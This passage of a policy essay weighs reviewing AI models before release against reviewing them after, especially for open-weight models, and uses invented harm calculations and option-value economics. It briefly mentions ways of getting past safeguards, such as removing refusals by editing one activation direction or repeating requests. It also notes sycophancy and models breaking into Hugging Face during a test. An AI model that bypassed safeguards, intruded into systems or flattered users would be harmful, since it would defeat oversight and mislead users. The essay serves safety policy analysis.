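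Deadlines seem to influence how long fixes take. The Zero Day Initiative reports security flaws to software companies and gives them 120 days to fix them. *SoK* (2026) examined a sample of 1,417 of these cases and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so companies apparently use most of the time they are given. American banking guidance sets no such deadline for finishing a late validation.

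### A formula for the harm prevented

Five things largely decide what a late review can achieve: whether it finds the flaw, how fast harm builds up, how long action takes, what share of copies the developer controls, and whether people can get the same harmful help elsewhere. Leaving substitutes aside for now, a simple formula combines the rest:

harm prevented = chance of a flaw × chance of finding it × share of copies controlled × harm still to come

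The last term is the harm the flaw, if it exists, would cause after the developer's action takes effect. It therefore depends on how quickly the harm occurs and how quickly the developer responds.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a review has an 80% chance of finding it. The flaw would cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over 100 days. A review completed after release leads to action that is finished by the end of day 21, when 79 units of harm are still to come.

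| Situation | Harm still to come | Share of copies controlled | Harm prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 100 | 100% | 4 |
| Late review, hosted model | 79 | 100% | 3.16 |
| Late review, open-weight model | 79 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Late review, hosted model, 60 units of harm in the first 21 days | 40 | 100% | 1.6 |

With a hosted model and evenly spread harm, the late review has about four-fifths of the value of an early one, but with open weights it has about 4%. Acting faster hardly helps with open weights. If the developer finished after one day instead of 21, the harm prevented would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20.

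Harm does not always build up evenly. Grok's output of sexualised pictures jumped within days, which is closer to the last row of the table. At JPMorgan, much of the damage came late. Senator Carl Levin (2013), who chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to bank regulators that heeding a risk warning from the end of February would have been in time to prevent the "disastrously large" trades of late March. A review finished a month after the new model came into use could have prevented a large part of the loss.

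### What the terms leave uncertain

A review that finds a flaw prevents harm only if someone acts on it. US bank examiners found that JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that its own validation group had rejected. The 80% in the example must therefore be the chance that the review finds the flaw and someone with authority responds. AI Frontiers points out that developers often provide no way to report a jailbreak, so outsiders who find a flaw may have nobody to tell.

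But a late review can draw on evidence from real use. If this raised the chance of finding the flaw from 80% to 95%, the late review of the hosted model would prevent 3.75 units, nearly as much as the early one. A developer can also have a model reviewed both before and after release. Testers from Britain's AI Security Institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and sent in more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. An attacker looking for a universal jailbreak would probably have triggered enough warnings to lose the account before finding one.

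The share of copies controlled is the hardest term to estimate. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, or about 2 million times in 21 days. But the harm a review can prevent depends on the share of future harm that comes from each copy. People who want a model for misuse are the least likely to give it up, so if a developer controls 5% of the copies, those copies may account for less than 5% of the harm.

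Distribution sites and commercial hosts can help increase the share. Solaiman and colleagues note that removing weights from the sites that distribute them can limit malicious users' access. Removal mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model. If help from these sites and hosts raised the share from 5% to 25%, the late review in the example would prevent 0.79 units instead of 0.16.

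### Substitutes and the cost of withdrawal

If people would use other tools to cause half of the hosted model's harm, the late review prevents 1.58 units of harm instead of 3.16. People could apparently have caused nearly all of the harm from the Fable 5 jailbreak with other tools, but much less of the harm from Grok's pictures.

The version a developer restores is also a substitute for the withdrawn one, and it may have a milder form of the same flaw, as GPT-4o's March version did.

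Withdrawing a model also deprives its users of something, and that loss has to be subtracted from the harm prevented. Once the review has found the flaw in the hosted model, withdrawing the model on day 21 prevents 79 units of harm, or 39.5 if half of it moves elsewhere. In that second case, withdrawal is worthwhile only if users lose less than 39.5 units. For the open-weight model the threshold is about 2 units, although users also lose less because they can keep their copies. Users often lose much less from a patch or a limit on one use than from a withdrawal, so the smaller measure can be the better choice even if it prevents somewhat less harm.

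Mistaken findings also do harm when they lead developers to withdraw sound models. Suppose the same review wrongly reports the flaw in 2% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw and the review finds it in 40. It also reports the flaw in 19 of the 950 sound ones, so about a third of withdrawals would be mistakes. A developer can reduce this harm by restricting the model while checking the finding, as long as the restriction is easy to lift.

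### Warnings and lessons

The formula counts only harm that the developer prevents by changing or removing copies. A review can also help people whom the developer does not control, and for open weights this may be its most useful result.

A warning works best when the person who runs the model does not want the harm. A company whose app uses Gemma has good reason to stop it from making up crimes, and can add a filter or switch models once it knows about the problem. A fraudster who clones voices will ignore the warning, but banks and families can still prepare for fake calls. If a warning in the invented example prevented a fifth of the harm from the copies outside the developer's control, it would prevent 0.60 units, nearly four times as much as withdrawing the developer's own copies.

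Some defenders respond to warnings quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined software flaws that organisations found with Anthropic's models in Project Glasswing. The security teams of Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu had no access to the model, yet they shipped fixes in a median of one day, the same as before. The study covers only public flaws that had a fix, so it may miss the most difficult ones.

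A warning can help attackers too. When programmers publish a fix for open-source software, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong, while users remain exposed until they install the new version. Anthropic studied 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between the published fix and its release to users, which was fast by industry standards but still long enough for an attack. *Whisper Leak* was held back for about five months so that willing providers could act first.

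Waiting to publish findings helps less when a model's weights are open, because no later patch will reach every copy. A reviewer can still warn defenders privately first, then tell the public what kind of harm to expect without publishing the method.

Lessons for the next release are as useful for open models as for hosted ones, because they do not depend on who holds the old copies. If the developer in the example would otherwise repeat the flaw in its next model, causing another 100 units of harm, learning about it in time prevents 4 units of harm on average, as much as the early review of the first model. If the chance of a repeat is only one in two, it prevents 2 units, still far more than the 0.16 prevented by withdrawing the open-weight model.

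By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a new test for sycophancy could be useful again within months. The company also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main concern of its safety work. OpenAI would have learned to test for sycophancy from a review before release, but it probably would not have learned how people would come to use the model.

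Microsoft's next speech model shows that a lesson can change how a model is designed as well as how it is tested. But Microsoft published no results for WizardLM-2, so other developers could learn little from that review. A late review of an open-weight model is useful mainly for what other people can learn from it, so it loses most of its value if the developer keeps the findings to itself.

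## Whether releases that cannot be undone should wait for validation

Once a model's weights are public, a late review can warn people about a flaw but can do very little about the copies they have already downloaded. Developers could avoid this by finishing validation before they publish, but people would go without a useful model until then. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to weigh the loss from this kind of delay against the chance of learning something important.

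### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about land that development would permanently change. Another economist, Claude Henry, published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land in the first of two periods, develop it in the second or preserve it. The owner does not yet know which use will turn out better but will find out before the second period begins. That knowledge can change the decision only if the owner has not already built on the land.

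The knowledge is worth the difference between what an owner gets by waiting and learning, and what the same owner would get by waiting and then deciding on today's averages:

option value = average of the best results − best of the average results

This difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always ignore the new information and choose as before. As Fisher notes, it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about the average result should still count it.

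The OECD's three conditions for option value are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Publishing weights meets the first two. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call publishing weights one-directional, since a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The third condition depends on the developer, because a delay achieves little if nobody tests the model during it.

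An irreversible choice can still be justified after accounting for option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". Fisher and Hanemann were correcting another economist who had confused option value with the net gain from waiting. Option value cannot be negative, but the net gain can be if the losses from waiting exceed the value of the knowledge gained.

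Later economists found cases in which the chance to learn does not favour waiting. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later. Fisher's version of the effect covers all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

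### An invented example

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 5% chance of being unsafe and doing 100 units of harm. A perfect review would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 8.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
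| Wait for the review, then publish only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Host now, and withdraw the model if the review finds it unsafe | 10 | −10 | 9.0 |

Waiting for the review is worth 7.6 units on average, 3.1 more than publishing now. A developer who compared publishing now only with never publishing would miss this and publish, because 4.5 is more than nothing. If the developer waited, learned nothing and then published, the delay would lower the average by 1.9, to 2.6. The review raises that average by 5.0, which is the option value.

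With the same figures, if no review is available, publishing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 9%. If the developer could have the review, publishing immediately makes sense only when that chance is below about 2%.

Hosting does best here because an unsafe hosted model does only 10 units of harm before its provider withdraws it. If that early harm exceeded 38 units, waiting would be better. This could happen with a model that helps design a pathogen, since a single answer may be enough to cause that much harm. The 9.0 for hosting also assumes that the provider acts on a bad finding and that users benefit as much from a hosted model as from an open one. If hosting provided less than about 8.5 of the 10 units of benefit, waiting and then publishing would be better.

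Real reviews sometimes pass an unsafe model. If such a model then does its full 100 units of harm, waiting is still better than publishing immediately unless the review misses more than 62% of unsafe models. A review that catches only 40% of unsafe models is therefore worth waiting for, provided that it costs no more than 2 units.

Nobody has reliable figures to replace these invented ones. The fullest survey of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the British government published. They describe estimates of how a release changes risk as complex and dependent on context, and say it is uncertain how well safeguards for open models would withstand real attacks. They still conclude that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what attackers could do by retraining the model. They think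 the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

### When the harm would happen anyway

Developers who publish weights argue most often that their model adds little marginal risk. OpenAI argued this for gpt-oss, as did the AI company Thinking Machines for two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. The testing covered general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, dangerous knowledge and hacking, and signs that the model might escape control. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that even then they gave attackers no help beyond what existing open models provide. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

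In the invented example, low marginal risk can justify publishing at once, because waiting is worse if the release adds fewer than 38 of the 100 units of harm and existing tools would cause the rest anyway. But the benefit has to be discounted in the same way, since honest users already have most of it if a similar model is available. If existing models account for the same share of the harm and the benefit, every figure shrinks in proportion and waiting is still better. Publishing at once is better only if the release adds proportionally more benefit than harm, as a model might if it was much better than its rivals in a minority language but no better at hacking.

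A developer also has to test a model to know that its marginal risk is low. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both did so before publishing, so their releases are not arguments against validation. Many developers have done much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. These are the paper's own standards, and some developers may have done tests they didn't publish, but few can have shown outsiders that their marginal risk was low.

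Bengio and colleagues, like OpenAI's researchers, worry that small increases in risk accumulate. If ten releases each raised the harm attackers can do by 10%, the total harm would grow about 2.6 times. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. One remedy would be to compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

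Open models trail hosted ones in hacking ability by a few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest hosted models before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The first open model to reach a given level of ability ends that time. A developer who compares that model only with hosted ones, and so finds nothing new, overlooks this loss.

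### What openness is worth

Open weights offer benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match. They give users privacy, a version that no provider can retire and the ability to adapt a model to their work, often at a much lower price. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. The hosted models performed as well as these open models or better, so the lower price sometimes came with weaker performance.

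Some supporters of open models care more about who holds power than about price. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against restrictions, warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories. The letter concedes that modified weights are difficult to trace or reverse, but opposes prohibition.

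The size of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so they relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Model weights differ enough from software code that the estimate is only a rough guide.

Waiting for validation postpones most of these benefits and cancels them only for models that fail. In the example, waiting is worthwhile unless the delay removes more than about 5.3 of the 10 units of benefit. For most uses, a few weeks' delay would remove far less than half of the model's value. Defenders against cyberattacks may have a stronger case for quick release. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that American companies ration their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing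 up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. It notes that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. That incident also shows that testing a model privately carries risk.

Openness helps defenders more in some fields than in others. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years. Defenders would then be far behind even if they received the same weights on the same day. He wants testing before release to settle such questions case by case.

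#### Research that needs the weights

Safety research by outsiders poses a harder problem for the argument from option value, because publication itself produces knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and accept that it strengthens the case for going ahead, at least in part. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill before it knows whether there is enough oil to sell. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anybody building on the land.

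Some AI safety research does resemble drilling. According to Thinking Machines, researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for instance, that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals, which they could not have done through an app or an API.

An oil company drills a few exploratory wells before it develops a whole field, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to learn. An AI developer can similarly give a few vetted researchers full access while keeping the weights private. Vetting leaves out people whom the developer doesn't know or doesn't want as critics, so an independent body should probably choose at least some of the researchers. Researchers can also study many general questions on open models that already exist.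 Publishing the weights exposes flaws that nobody thought to look for, but the developer then learns of them when it can no longer fix every copy.

### Rivals who publish anyway

A careful developer may also doubt that waiting changes anything if a competitor is about to publish a similar model. Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar with minimal evaluation. Accounting for the rival's release takes the same marginal-risk calculation, applied to a model that does not exist yet. In the example, waiting loses its advantage over publishing if the chance that a rival will soon cause the same harm is above 62%. This holds only if the rival's model would not bring the same benefits.

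Developers are poor judges of whether someone else will publish first, because each has a commercial reason to believe it. A rival's model may also lack the flaw in the developer's own. For example, VibeVoice could clone voices in August 2025, but a competitor might well have published a speech model without that ability.

Some sources apply the argument to countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to build safer ones rather than leave open models to China. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, and ORF Middle East claims that restrictions have already moved the frontier of open models to Chinese labs.

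That last claim is doubtful. American rules have not stopped developers from publishing weights, and the government's review programme reportedly exempts open models, so the Chinese lead probably has other causes. But Hedlin's proposal fits well with waiting for validation, because the United States could not offer the world safer open models without first checking that they were safer.

The Chinese company Z.ai wrote its framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and the two recommend suspending a release that crosses certain lines. Short delays also seem to do little harm to a model's popularity, since gpt-oss became widely used despite its postponement.

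### Validation that is never complete

Even people who want more testing admit that it is never complete. Tse and colleagues note that evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and Thinking Machines calls safety testing imperfect but essential. Developers would never release a model if they had to wait until there was nothing left to check.

The invented example suggests when to stop testing. Suppose a first month of testing catches 60% of unsafe models and reduces the benefit by 2 units. Waiting that month is worth 5.6, compared with 4.5 for publishing at once. If a second month reduces the benefit by another 2 units and raises the share caught to 70%, the value falls to 4.2, which is less than publishing without any testing. Another month with the same loss of benefit is worthwhile only if it catches at least 38 more of every hundred unsafe models.

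A rule that requires validation should name the tests, the standard for passing and a date by which the reviewers must answer. The developer can then say it has completed validation without claiming that the model is free of flaws. A fixed deadline can lead reviewers to skip difficult work, as happened at JPMorgan, so they should be able to ask for more time if they give a specific reason.

Which tests a review includes matters more than how long it lasts. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. A week spent retraining such models might catch many dangerous ones that a month spent measuring how often they refuse would miss. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate attackers who fine-tune the weights, edit them or merge them with other models, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes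 materially.

A weak review can still do harm, because it can give a developer false confidence and people may take less care with a model that has passed. The 62% limit holds only if passing changes nobody's behaviour. If passing makes users less careful, the review has to catch more than four in ten unsafe models to be worth the wait.

### Rules that stop at the border

A national rule covers only the developers and distributors that the country can reach. Private rules are no easier to enforce across borders. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

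This is a serious objection to an American rule in particular, because the strongest open models come from China and the rule would miss the models that most need checking. It would still cover whatever American developers publish next. A review of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, for example, could prevent harm from that model, except where a foreign model offers the same help.

MacCarthy's proposal to make safety reviews a condition of sale would give foreign developers a reason to test their models, but it would not stop them from publishing elsewhere. Anthropic wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, which would burden its own hosted models as well as the open models it competes with.

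### Opening a model in stages

Several intermediate steps exist between a hosted model and public weights, and three groups have proposed using them. Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. They want national AI safety institutes to set thresholds and testing methods until formal international standards exist. They also suggest that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

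Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model with ordinary documentation and monitoring. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting while reviewers consider the weights. For a red model, the developer suspends publication and evaluates the model again.

Under the framework, a model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining and how well society could cope. An open model should reach the danger level at a lower ability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot block anyone from using it. The largest open models are hard for most people to retrain, but this gives limited protection because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. The framework does not say how much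 lower the threshold should be, which leaves developers a lot of room to decide in their own favour.

Thinking Machines describes the steps in more practical detail. Defenders get early access to repair their systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model while it remains on the provider's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning step because it sells a service for fine-tuning hosted models, but its reasoning holds for other providers too.

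The owner in the land example gains only information by waiting. Staging a release also gives defenders time to make a later release safer. A model that would be dangerous to publish today may be acceptable in six months, once people have repaired the weaknesses it can find. A decision not to publish should therefore not be permanent.

Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should allow or stop a model's move to the next stage. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows why such a standard matters. Security partners evaluated the model before Z.ai published the weights in August 2026. About a month later, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report calling the model a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic is a competitor, and Z.ai had given a similar warning itself. But if Anthropic is right, its finding would have been far more useful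 before the release, and no agreed standard required Z.ai to ask for outside findings or wait for them.

### Five possible rules

Governments or companies could base several different rules on these arguments. Each rule would depend on assumptions about how fast harm occurs, what reviewers can find and whether developers act on the findings.

| Rule | What developers may do before validation is complete | What has to be true |
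|---|---|---|
| No release before validation | Test the model privately | Even a hosted model can do great harm before its provider withdraws it |
| A ban only for open weights | Host any model | Providers withdraw unsafe hosted models in time, and nearly every open model is risky enough to justify a delay |
| A ban only above a capability threshold | Publish less capable models; host the others | Testers can measure dangerous abilities, including those that retraining adds |
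| Hosting first | Host the model for a set period before publishing it | Somebody looks for serious dangers, and the developer will cancel publication if they find any |
| An exception for urgent need | Release early with limits and monitoring | The need is real, and the controls still work after release |

A ban on all releases before validation is the safest of these rules, but in the example it yields 1.4 units less than hosting. It suits models whose early harm could be very large, such as those that might give meaningful help with biological weapons. For a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, it would make users wait for the release to gain protection that a quick rollback can mostly provide if the earlier version is sound. The case for a ban also depends on how quickly the provider acts. X took five days to limit Grok at all, so a hosted model can do much more harm than the provider's technical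 control would suggest.

A ban covering every open-weight model would lose much of the benefit of openness and prevent little harm. It fits the argument from irreversibility most directly, but it ignores how much models differ. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. For most small models, the chance of serious harm is probably well below the 2% at which waiting starts to make sense in the example, and a single student or volunteer could not pay for a full review.

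Requiring only models above a capability threshold to wait avoids most of this drawback. This requires a quick first test to sort models, and a margin for improvements made after release. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. Tests of hacking or biology skills are more relevant, though developers have a reason to keep their models' scores just below the threshold. Independent testers with access to the weights would make this harder.

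Hosting the model before publishing it recovers some of the benefit lost by waiting. If users of the hosted version get half of the 2 units of benefit they would otherwise miss, and an unsafe model again does 10 units of harm before withdrawal, hosting during the review and publishing afterwards is worth about 8.05 units, compared with 7.6 for releasing nothing during the review. Hosting first remains better if it recovers at least about a quarter of the lost benefit. But a fixed hosting period does not ensure validation, because it may end on the promised date without any published outside tests, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

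These two rules work best together. Above the threshold, a developer would host the model while independent reviewers tested the weights, and publish them only if the model passed. Below it, the developer could publish after basic checks. The case for this combination assumes only that some open models may be dangerous and that a review can find a fair share of them. If American courts treat weights as speech, a short review with a fixed deadline and a right of appeal would probably be easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

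The banks' exception for urgent need fits hosted models much better than open ones. SR 26-2 suggests that banks limit or monitor early use. A provider can do this on its own servers, but nobody can add such controls to weights that others have already downloaded. If a hospital or power company under attack urgently needed an unvalidated model, the developer could give it hosted access or supply the weights privately under a contract, and would rarely need to publish them. A private copy could still leak, so the developer should keep the number of recipients small.
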